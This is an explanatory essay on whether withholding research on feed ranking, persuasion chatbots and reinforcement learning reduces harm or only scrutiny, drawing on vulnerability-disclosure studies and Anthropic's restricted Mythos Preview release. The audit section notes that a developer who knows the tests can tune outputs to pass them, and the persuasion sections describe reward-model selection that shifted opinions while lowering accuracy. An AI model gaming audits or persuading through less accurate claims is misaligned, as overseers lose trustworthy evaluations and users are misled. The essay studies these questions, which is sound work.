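# Does Withholding Research on Optimization Methods Reduce Harm or Only Reduce Scrutiny?

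## What can be withheld about an optimization method, and from whom?

Companies, scientists and governments sometimes withhold research on optimization methods, which adjust a system to score higher on a chosen measure, such as clicks, changed opinions or correct answers. They argue that publishing the research would help people who want to abuse the methods. Critics reply that those who withhold the research already run the systems most likely to do harm, so withholding it mainly hinders people trying to check those systems.

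The dispute over withholding artificial intelligence (AI) research became public in 2019, when OpenAI did not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing "concerns about malicious applications". Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, describe a divided field in which some researchers backed the decision, while one prominent critic suggested that it was either futile or a way to create hype. The debate is difficult partly because "withholding" covers several different acts. For example, a company can publish a method in full but withhold everything an outsider would need to check its effects.

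### How the methods work

A social media feed comes from a ranking system, software that scores posts and decides which ones a user sees first. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sets out the mechanism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. For each user and each post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability of every kind of reaction. The platform multiplies each probability by a set weight and adds up the results:

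ranking score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare)

This example uses three invented posts, with a weight of 1 for a like and 5 for a comment. The last two columns differ only in the weight for a reshare.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | P(reshare) | Score, reshare weight 10 | Score, reshare weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
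| Notice of a road closure | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 1.15 | 0.43 |

With the same posts, users and predictions, the higher weight puts the angry post first and the photo last. The lower weight puts the photo first, the angry post second and the road closure last.

Facebook made a change of this sort. Its 2018 formula gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like. In 2019 the company realized that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight for comments high. Narayanan reconstructed this largely from documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen leaked. He suspects that the second formula backfired too, since divisive posts draw comments, but he cannot confirm this without more leaks.

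Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a workshop with people from seven large platforms in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. They confirm that the core of a feed's ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predicted reactions, but the full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms.

Chatbots that shift opinions rely on a different procedure. A language model first learns to predict text, and any training its developer does afterwards is called post-training. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 56,283 political conversations to build a reward model, which predicts how good an output is, where "good" meant that the human partner's opinion moved. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the one with the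 highest score. On models that anyone can download, this added 2.3 percentage points to an average opinion shift of 7.3. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations added almost nothing.

The third kind of method is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by trial and error, making rewarded behaviour more likely. Subbarao Kambhampati, who peer-reviewed a paper on the R1 models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, described the procedure in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The model makes, say, 15 guesses at a mathematics problem. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess 0, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. If all 15 are wrong, the model learns nothing. If the guesses are independent, a model that is right one time in twenty has about a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of at least one correct guess, while a model that is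 right one time in a thousand has a 1.5% chance. So RL needs a model that already guesses fairly well, and someone who has only the method may gain nothing from it.

### What a copier needs and what an auditor needs

"Weights" has two senses in this field. Ranking weights are the few multipliers that engineers set by hand in a feed's formula. Model weights are the learned numbers inside a model, often billions of them, and the model's code cannot reproduce its behaviour without them. Both can be kept secret, along with much else. In the table, a copier is someone who wants to reproduce the method, and an auditor is anyone independent of the holder who tests what the system does, such as an academic, journalist, evaluator or regulator.

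| What the holder can withhold | Value to a copier | Value to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The idea | Essential, but often public | Background |
| The full recipe, including settings and ranking weights | High | High: it reveals what the holder chose to optimize |
| The code | Saves labour | Modest without models and data |
| The model weights | Very high: the trained system itself | High for language models |
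| The training data | High, though substitutes exist | High: faults often start there |
| Records of what users saw | Low | Essential for feeds |
| Findings about harm | Usually low | High: they tell an auditor where to look |
| Access to the live system | Some: outputs can train an imitation | The minimum for any test |

Twitter, now X, provided a good test of these layers in March 2023, when it published the code of its recommendation algorithm. In *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes what was missing. Twitter kept the trained models and their data private because releasing them would have violated users' privacy. It withheld even the training code for most of the classifiers that detect rule-breaking posts, for fear that people would game them. The ranking weights were not in the code either, and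 the company had to publish them separately. Outsiders could not run the system to learn why a particular tweet had reached a particular person. A rival could copy Twitter's engineering from the code but little of the system's behaviour, since, as Narayanan notes, two models that learn from the same data with different algorithms behave more alike than two that learn from different data with the same algorithm.

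The published weights did help outside researchers. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) simulated X with 50,000 sampled users and the platform's published weights for replies, retweets and likes, varying only the scoring rule, but the researchers still had to train their own ranker. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X released new feed code in January 2026.

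The persuasion method is easier to copy. The preprint of the chatbot study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), reports that a reward model made Llama-8B, a small downloadable model, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The team put its code online. Besides the method, the free model and a stock of conversations, the team needed one proprietary component, a reward model that it made by fine-tuning GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. This result challenges the view that publication never helps an abuser.

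*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit needs at least black-box access, the ability to feed inputs to a system and see its outputs, because concrete evidence about a system can come only from the system itself. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this minimum falls well short. An auditor can't try every possible input, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs to pass them. With the model weights, an auditor can search for failures far more efficiently and can retrain the model slightly to bring out dormant harmful abilities. Documents, data and the developer's own test results let an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it.

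Much of this is irrelevant to feeds, where the question is what people saw and how it affected them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a Stanford-led study, which found that X's "For You" feed wrongly treats outrage as interest. That finding is useful to a regulator but doesn't help anyone build a copy of the algorithm.

Auditors and copiers both need access to a model's weights, but engineers can let auditors work on the weights without letting thieves take them. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run whatever tests they like on a model remotely but cannot copy its parameters. This is a form of what the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access, which *Structured access* (2022) defines as letting approved people use or study a system at arm's length, under set conditions. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models*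 contrasts it with open-sourcing, where anyone may download a copy. The usual channel is an API, an interface through which a program can query a model or request a platform's data. How well structured access serves auditors depends on the terms. Drawing on interviews with AI researchers about their needs, *Structured Access for Third Party Research* reports that insufficient access often limits their work and that the access required varies greatly between research areas.

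Two rows of the table have exceptions. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that their base model's training data may have unintentionally included outputs of OpenAI's models, so a copier can learn something from a live system alone. A finding can also serve as an instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that chatbots persuade best when told to supply facts and evidence, and a propagandist can put that instruction into a prompt right away.

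### Who withholds, and why

Companies hold most of what matters here, and they give the widest range of reasons for withholding it. OpenAI cited safety in 2019, and Google said that year that it reviews research for potential abuse before sharing it. Twitter's release involved privacy and the security of its defences. Competition is another reason. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) recounts an April 2025 Financial Times report that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. The new approach made it harder to publish both commercially valuable techniques and work that could expose weaknesses in products, which is the sort of finding an auditor would most want. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

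For feeds, Narayanan doubts the competitive argument altogether. Platforms' algorithms closely resemble one another, and their engineers already describe them at conferences. But companies seldom share what effects the algorithms have. In 2023 he knew of only two published studies in which major platforms had examined the effects of their own algorithms.

Individual scientists withhold too, mostly without any announcement. Whittlestone and Ovadya point out that few researchers always publish a system that others can run, and that many leave out the models, data or code, often for practical and commercial reasons. Governments can classify work on grounds of national security, or make their approval a condition of research they carry out. In the persuasion study a government body did have a say, since a board at the UK AI Security Institute was among those that approved the research. The institute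 then publicized the results itself, in AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*

These reasons can all be sincere, and an outsider usually cannot tell which one led to the decision. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions to govern such decisions, partly so that laboratories could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

### Outsider misuse and the holder's own deployment

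Withholding an optimization method can slow misuse by outsiders who would get it only through publication, but not harm from the system the holder already runs, because the holder has the method.

In the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they took to be equal in scale and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. The later version moved opinions by 3.5 percentage points more, and the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate was about 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had not published what it changed. The more persuasive version still went into use, while the researchers could measure the difference from outside but could not say what had caused it. They also could not isolate the effect of size in other companies' models, because the training was "opaque".

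A holder can reduce this harm by switching a system off or never building it, but those are decisions about use and would work just as well if the method were public. Keeping a system in-house only partly limits its use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate at both companies over reserving their most powerful future models for internal use. That would keep the models from outside abusers, but the companies would go on using them, and researchers interviewed in *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) say that companies have often not applied safeguards internally. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

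Which harm is larger in a given case depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from disclosure, which is the subject of offence-defence theory.

### What evidence would count

If withholding reduces harm, there should be a long delay before outsiders get an equivalent method, fewer incidents in the meantime, or abusers using weaker tools. Delay helps even if the secret eventually gets out, because defenders can use the time, as they routinely do in computer security. If withholding reduces scrutiny, there should be fewer independent studies, problems that come to light later, and company claims that nobody can verify. DeepSeek instead opened its claims to verification by submitting its models to peer review. Kambhampati said the company "basically showed its hand", and that others could check and improve the algorithms. It was still unclear how the models arrive at their answers.

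If a company withholds a method and no abuse follows, it is hard to tell whether secrecy worked. Nobody may have wanted the method, or somebody may have worked it out alone and used it unnoticed. The hardest possibility to rule out is that an abuser would have obtained the knowledge anyway, so withholding it prevented nothing. Lost scrutiny is just as hard to count, because a study that no one could begin leaves no record.

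Even the platform that uses an optimization method has limited knowledge of its effects. Platforms measure changes with A/B tests, which give a random group of users the new version and compare them with everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook once removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for such a group. Those users were slightly more active than the rest after a month but less active after two years, so a team that stopped at one month would have drawn the wrong conclusion. A/B tests cannot, in principle, reliably measure harm to a whole society. If a feed damages elections or journalism, both groups live with the damage, and the difference between them can be zero however large the harm is.

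The remaining evidence is mostly indirect. It includes how long a rival takes to independently reach a laboratory's secret result, how many studies appear before and after a platform closes its API, and how much time passes between a company's staff documenting a problem and anyone outside learning of it.

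## When does publishing a method do more harm than good?

In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Scholars have used the idea to study weapons such as the machine gun. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applies it to research, since a published result can help both people who want to misuse a technology and people who want to stop them.

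### Older work on secrecy

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that whether a disclosure improves security depends on how much it helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. On this account, the computer security maxim "there is no security through obscurity" and the Second World War slogan "loose lips sink ships" can each be right under different conditions.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
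|---|---|---|
| **Little help to attackers** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Much help to attackers** | Military secrecy | Information sharing |

How well secrecy protects a system depends largely on how often an attacker can try. Hidden defences work well against an army that meets them for the first time, but a hacker can probe a firewall repeatedly with little effort and learn from each failure, so secrecy protects the firewall less well.

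Owners of secrets also have motives unrelated to security. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats the wish to beat rivals as a separate motive, one that can favour trade secrets in one market and open standards in another. Swire, in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compared an owner who hides defences to a monopolist, and used the comparison to identify ways markets might produce the wrong amount of openness.

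Many AI researchers now use vocabulary from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The hazard can come from detailed data, such as a weapon blueprint, or from a bare idea. It can also come from attention, since an adversary has countless ways to do harm and benefits from learning which ones experts fear most. Withholding code does not reduce this last hazard, and conspicuous concealment can increase it by suggesting that the secret is valuable. Bostrom also listed the risk that a competitor obtains a firm's intellectual property, which is a hazard to the firm but may benefit the public. He warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

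Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In their model, the government looks for weak points to fix, terrorists look for weak points to attack, and public information speeds up both searches. Releasing information does more good than harm if people on the government's side, including outside academics, find and fix weak points much faster than terrorists find them. In one of their examples, two academics used public data on fingerprint readers to show that known terrorists could get past US border checks by degrading their fingerprints. The border programme's managers had never considered this. The proposed fix, checking more fingers when the prints were poor, worked even against someone who knew about it.

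The calculation changes when the government already knows about a weakness. Release makes terrorists more likely to hear of the target, but it can lead to a better defence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that terrorists attack any site they know about, and that release guarantees they know about this one but cuts their chance of success from 50% to 30%. If they had an 80% chance of knowing without the release, it lowers the risk of a successful attack from 40% (0.8 × 0.5) to 30%. If they had only a 10% chance, it raises the risk from 5% to 30%.

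Shapiro and Siegel thought the case for release was strongest for privately owned targets in weakly regulated industries. The owners bear only part of the losses from an attack, so they spend too little on preventing one. Social media companies are in a similar position, since much of the harm from a bad feed falls on other people. The model assumes that whoever holds the secret wants what is best for society, which Shapiro and Siegel acknowledged is not true of every official. In their survey of 186 US homeland security officials, 40% gave "a lot" of weight to possible political backlash when deciding what to share, and 60% said recent changes in information control had made society no safer from terrorism or less safe.

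### Early proposals for AI

By 2018 AI researchers were proposing that laboratories assess the risks of some work before publishing it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, worked out what this might involve for AI-generated audio, video, images and text. They suggested that, instead of releasing work immediately, a laboratory could set a later release date, reconsider every two months, or wait until someone else had published the same technique.

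They valued delay because of what they called the access ratchet. Once a tool is easy to use and abusers have found it worthwhile, nobody can take it back. Before that point, a capability can exist for years without doing much damage. Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in live video, was three years old when they wrote. Its developers had kept the code private, and nobody had turned the technique into an easy-to-use product.

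In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 machine learning researchers in autumn 2019, about 17% of those they contacted. Of these, 59% supported reviewing work before publication if it might have an adverse impact. But 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22% said the same of the trained model.

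### The factors

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, a factor they call counterfactual possession. An attacker may discover a method independently or learn it from another attacker. The more likely this is, the less harm publication does and the less withholding can prevent.

An attacker must also be able to understand the research and apply it. Some attackers never read research, and others lack the money or expertise to use it. Occasionally a publication contains everything an attacker needs. Defensive research can help attackers too. In 2019 a team built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, along with a system for detecting them. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

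How much publication helps defenders also depends on what they already know or could discover themselves. A warning is redundant if a technology can be misused in only one obvious way, but valuable if it reveals one of many hidden weaknesses. Defenders who employ their own AI researchers may not need the publication.

Defence also depends on how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to distribute. Software companies can often patch a flaw within weeks and send out the patch automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only completely effective remedy was to give up master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

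AI misuse often resembles the lock problem. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone, exploiting people's habit of recognizing each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and few people would want to lose it. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real voices as fake.

For these reasons, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They argued from theory and did not measure misuse before and after publication. They also left out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress, so publishing could still be worthwhile even when it worsens security.

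### Who gains most from a publication?

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The table illustrates this effect with invented figures for each of three attackers' chances of ending up with a working method.

| Attacker | Nothing published | Paper published | Paper and ready-to-run code published |
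|---|---|---|---|
| Lone scammer | 0% | 5% | 60% |
| Small propaganda firm | 10% | 70% | 90% |
| Well-funded state agency | 90% | 98% | 99% |

Publishing the paper raises the propaganda firm's chances by 60 percentage points and barely changes the others'. Releasing the code as well raises the scammer's chances by a further 55 points and the state agency's by only one. Trained model weights would help anyone who can't afford the training.

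People who favour publication often use state agencies as their example of an attacker, and these agencies hardly need the help. Shevlane and Dafoe object that many other wrongdoers have far less talent and computing power. Even an attacker who could rebuild a system from a paper might never have thought of it without the paper.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

One reason to doubt that restricted release works, according to Whittlestone and Ovadya, is that another group will probably develop and release a technology if enough people want it. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave this out. They consider whether attackers might discover the method themselves, but they think a researcher should ignore the chance that other researchers will publish it and instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

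Suppose ten laboratories have found the same method, and publishing it would let outsiders do 100 units of harm a month. If one laboratory withholds it, another publishes a month later, so the first prevents only 100 units. Each laboratory can conclude that withholding the method is nearly pointless, and all ten can publish. But if all ten withhold it, and attackers need 36 months to discover it, the laboratories together prevent 3,600 units.

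This is a good argument for a common rule, but some laboratories might not follow it. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the defector problem, since a group that breaks the agreement can gain a competitive edge. If one of the ten publishes after a month, the other nine will again have prevented only 100 units by staying silent. A laboratory that has to decide alone can't reasonably ignore that possibility. And if ten laboratories found the method, some attackers may soon find it too.

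A rule of silence would also hinder auditors more than one company's silence does. When a single company hides how it trains its models, auditors can still learn a good deal from its competitors' papers. If every company does so, auditors lose that source too. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves note that openness gives outsiders some view of projects inside laboratories, and that holding laboratories accountable requires it.

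### Harm that nobody intended

Shevlane and Dafoe's main analysis covers direct, intentional misuse and sets aside technology that people use incautiously or that contains an unsafe defect. Much of the harm from a method holder's own system comes from such incautious use or defects, as with Facebook's heavy weighting of reshares.

Their Appendix B briefly extends the framework to unintended harm. Its examples include a graduate student who released a computer worm that he meant to be harmless but that proved far more virulent than he expected, and the common claim that YouTube's recommender favours politically radical content, although its designers did not intend this. In these cases, the attacker is replaced by someone who uses a technology negligently or puts other goals ahead of the risks. A researcher should ask whether publication would lead to more such use, and whether it would draw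 attention to the danger or help people find a solution. With unintended harm, people can often fix the technology itself as well as the environment around it. Other researchers might do this after publication, or the developers might delay publication until they have solved the problem.

Delaying publication makes sense for a text generator that produces offensive language and that nobody uses yet. It makes much less sense for a recommender that YouTube already runs, because delaying a paper about it would not protect viewers. Unless other companies would copy the fault, publishing the paper adds no harm and still helps defenders. The argument in Appendix B doesn't go this far.

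The main text treats Facebook as a likely defender because the company employs many AI researchers and spends heavily on preventing misuse of its platform. That is reasonable when spammers attack Facebook, but when Facebook's own ranking formula is causing the harm, the company responsible has the expertise, and the people who most need the information are outside it.

### Adding the holder's harm

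A simple model can put both kinds of harm on the same scale. Withholding reduces total harm when:

outsider harm per month × months of delay > (holder's harm per month × extra months uncorrected) + loss from later defences

How much harm attackers would do with a method each month depends largely on their ability to apply it, and how long withholding delays them depends on when they would get it without publication. Withholding can also increase the harm attackers do once they have the method, because defenders start preparing later. This increase is close to zero if no defence exists, and withholding can even reduce later harm if the holder uses the delay to warn defenders privately.

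Harm caused by the method's holder counts against secrecy only if publication would help correct it. If auditors would find the fault anyway, or if the holder would ignore their findings, secrecy does not prolong the harm.

The two cases below are illustrations with invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm. In the first, a laboratory has discovered a dangerous method that it does not use, and outsiders would need three years to find it. In the second, a platform hides a ranking formula that spammers would work out within three months. Hiding the formula also leaves a fault in it uncorrected for an extra six months.

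| | Laboratory's unused method | Platform's ranking formula |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider harm per month | 100 | 2 |
| Months of delay | 36 | 3 |
| **Harm that withholding prevents** | **3,600** | **6** |
| Holder's harm per month | 0 | 10 |
| Extra months uncorrected | 0 | 6 |
| Loss from later defences | 0 | 0 |
| **Harm that withholding adds** | **0** | **60** |

Withholding prevents 3,600 units of harm in the laboratory's case and adds a net 54 in the platform's. A different delay could change either result. If spammers needed more than 30 months (60 ÷ 2) to work out the formula, the platform's secrecy would reduce total harm. If outsiders already had the laboratory's method, the delay would be zero and withholding would prevent nothing, although the method would be just as dangerous. If late defences added 600 units of harm, the laboratory would need a delay of more than six months for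 withholding to reduce total harm.

Justifying the withholding of a method therefore requires an estimate of how long it will stay secret, as well as evidence that it is dangerous. Whoever holds the method often knows most about how long the secret will last, but also has a motive to exaggerate.

The model is crude because it treats every month alike and can't properly represent irreversible harm. It also treats publication as all or nothing, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing different forms of disclosure. The platform in the second case could publish what it knows about the fault and keep the formula secret, which might remove most of the six extra months without giving spammers much help.

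### Predictions for the three methods

The general method for ranking a feed is already public. Even people with little technical skill could use the exact weights to promote their posts, but they can also post many versions of a message and count the views. Swire thought this sort of easy, repeated probing weakens secrecy. The platform can also change its formula centrally, so publishing the weights should cause a limited rise in manipulation that the platform can counter, and hiding them should gain little time. A large and lasting rise in spam after publication would be evidence against this prediction. Spam filters may be an exception, since Ovadya and Whittlestone mention the view that secrecy is crucial to them.

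The case for withholding looks strongest for persuasion. Even small teams can copy published techniques, so publication can help many groups that would not have developed them alone. The techniques also exploit people's willingness to change their minds when they hear what sound like facts, which can't be patched like a software flaw. If the techniques are hard to discover, withholding them should keep them from many abusers for a long time. If independent groups keep finding them within months, withholding delays abuse only briefly and mainly hides how persuasive the companies' own chatbots are.

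Reinforcement learning requires a capable model to start from and often a lot of computing power, so publishing a method should matter most to well-funded laboratories slightly behind the leaders. These laboratories are also the most likely to discover the method themselves, so secrecy should delay them by months. Secrecy should make little difference to small-scale abusers until someone releases the weights of a trained model and they no longer need to do the training. These predictions would be wrong if competitors failed for years to match a secret method, or if abusers with small budgets began training dangerous models from published recipes.

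## What happened when software flaws, ciphers, pathogens and nuclear data were kept secret?

Computer security offers the best test of these predictions because security companies log attacks on thousands of flaws, some disclosed before a fix existed and some only afterwards. Cryptography, biology and nuclear physics have only a few cases each, but several of those secrets were kept for years, and later disclosures showed how useful the secrecy had been.

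### What publishing a software flaw does

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can exploit. Someone who finds one can publish it immediately, which security researchers call full disclosure, or tell the vendor privately and wait for a patch. In the 1990s, researchers tired of slow vendors set up public mailing lists where they posted flaws, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them.

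Publishing software flaws seems to make vendors fix them sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, combined records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of flaws, with records from the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a still-unfixed flaw at any given moment. For a vendor with a constant 1% chance of patching each day, that would cut the average wait from 100 days to about 40. Flaws were not disclosed at random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that people publish.

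Publication also attracts attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured this with 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They searched nine weeks of network traffic from between November 2002 and December 2003 for attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. They compared how attacks on a flaw changed after its publication with how attacks on flaws that were still secret changed over the same period.

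On this comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch for a published flaw removed 0.48. Revealing a flaw and its patch together added about 0.25. The patch also helped attackers, probably because they could see what the vendor had changed. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication when there was no patch and 16 days after when there was one. Many users had still not installed the patch by then.

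These figures are shaky. Attackers attacked only 44 of the 328 flaws, and the estimated effect of publication fell from 0.74 attacks a day to 0.11 in a regression that allowed for differences between flaws. In that regression, patching a published flaw increased attacks. Honeypots also count attempts rather than damage, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organization. Someone with a valuable secret flaw would probably use it in that kind of attack, so the study probably underestimates the harm that secret flaws do.

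*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws that the finder first reported privately. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the firms, but they also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), an earlier analysis of 960 clients of a security company, found slightly fewer attacks under full disclosure.

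In their summary for the LSE, Ransbotham and Mitra infer that full disclosure also speeds up defence, since attackers abandon a flaw once it stops working. They don't conclude that either policy is better. The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come before people have patched. The effect of full disclosure was also larger when many flaws appeared at once and defenders were busy. Firms that pay for monitoring are better protected than most households or small charities.

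### Is it worth finding flaws at all?

The case for reporting flaws assumes that an attacker would otherwise find them. In 2004 the security engineer Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned that assumption. Suppose an honest researcher is the first person to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it and break into computers whose owners have not patched, at a cost C_pub. If the researcher stays silent, there is a probability p that an attacker finds it too. That attacker exploits it privately for a while, at a cost C_priv, and then it becomes public anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected cost only if:

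p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, disclosing a flaw reduces harm only when the chance that someone else would find it exceeds 80%. Rescorla thought the real chance was much lower. In data on several operating systems, the rate of discovery showed no clear decline over time, which suggested that the supply of flaws was practically endless and that two people searching would rarely find the same one.

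The security engineer Ben Laurie objected that attackers can't exploit a flaw once it is fixed, however many others remain. Rescorla replied that they can't exploit a flaw known only to an honest finder either, so the risk depends on how likely attackers are to learn of it.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) examined 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004. Fourteen (7.69%) had at least two independent finders before Microsoft released a patch. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% in a later set of more than 2,600 flaws in various products, and 21.9% for Android phones in 2016 and 2017.

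Under Rescorla's formula, a 7.69% chance of rediscovery still makes silence the better choice unless private exploitation does more than 12 times as much damage as public exploitation. But Ozment counted only rediscoveries that people reported to Microsoft while it was working on a patch, usually for months, whereas the formula requires the chance over the program's whole life. The formula also leaves out pressure on vendors. Rescorla saw no good data on that in 2004, but the patching study later supplied some.

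Later evidence mostly contradicts Rescorla, at least for programs that many people examine. Ozment found signs that researchers were using up the flaws in an old version of the OpenBSD operating system, though a later analysis with more data found that this was happening more slowly. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) studied rediscovery rates in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and concluded that finding and patching flaws made it harder for attackers to find their own. Rescorla may still be right about obscure programs that nobody patches.

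### Secrecy with a deadline

Most of the industry settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately to the vendor, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and they agree on a date for publication. The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes and tests a patch. The finder publishes when the patch comes out, or can publish without one if the deadline passes. CERT/CC normally gives vendors 45 days, and Google's security research team, Project Zero, gives them 90.

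A disclosure deadline pressures a vendor to patch a flaw before it is made public. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a body that acts in the public interest and a vendor that would prefer to take its time. In the model, the body should set a shorter deadline than the vendor wants, rather than publish immediately or keep the flaw secret permanently. A longer wait can give someone else time to find the flaw, as happened with one in Ozment's sample that Microsoft took 758 days to patch.

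Under this arrangement, the vendor can keep the flaw secret only until a date someone else sets. A company that hides a fault in its own ranking system usually has no such deadline.

In 2026, AI began to find flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that about 50 organizations using the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about two months, and that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching them. A small team of volunteers can meet a 45-day deadline for one flaw but perhaps not for 50, and extending the deadline gives other people with similar AI more time to find the same flaws. Attackers can also use AI to turn a released patch into an attack more quickly, so users may have much less than the 16 days the honeypots recorded. A fixed deadline made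 more sense when finding and exploiting a flaw both took skilled people a long time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, to give the software industry time to prepare. The announcement, quoted in Willison (2026), said that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that such abilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

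Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners for the programme of that name, and says that more than 40 other organizations also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it said it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including operators in power, water and healthcare, sectors the first group had largely left out. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

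Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, became generally available on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The related Mythos 5 went only to Glasswing partners, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, and the company disabled both models for everyone. It restored global access to Fable 5 after the government relaxed the controls on 30 June (Fortune, 2026). The Mythos line stayed restricted, and Mythos 5.1 went only to a small set of vetted organizations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

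The delay was nine weeks for a filtered model of this class and longer for the less restricted version. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, which would limit how much time its own restrictions could gain.

Outsiders were able to check some of the claims behind the restriction. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK institute AISI, describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so. The network had no active defenders, and AISI could not say whether the model would have captured a well-defended one.

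Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

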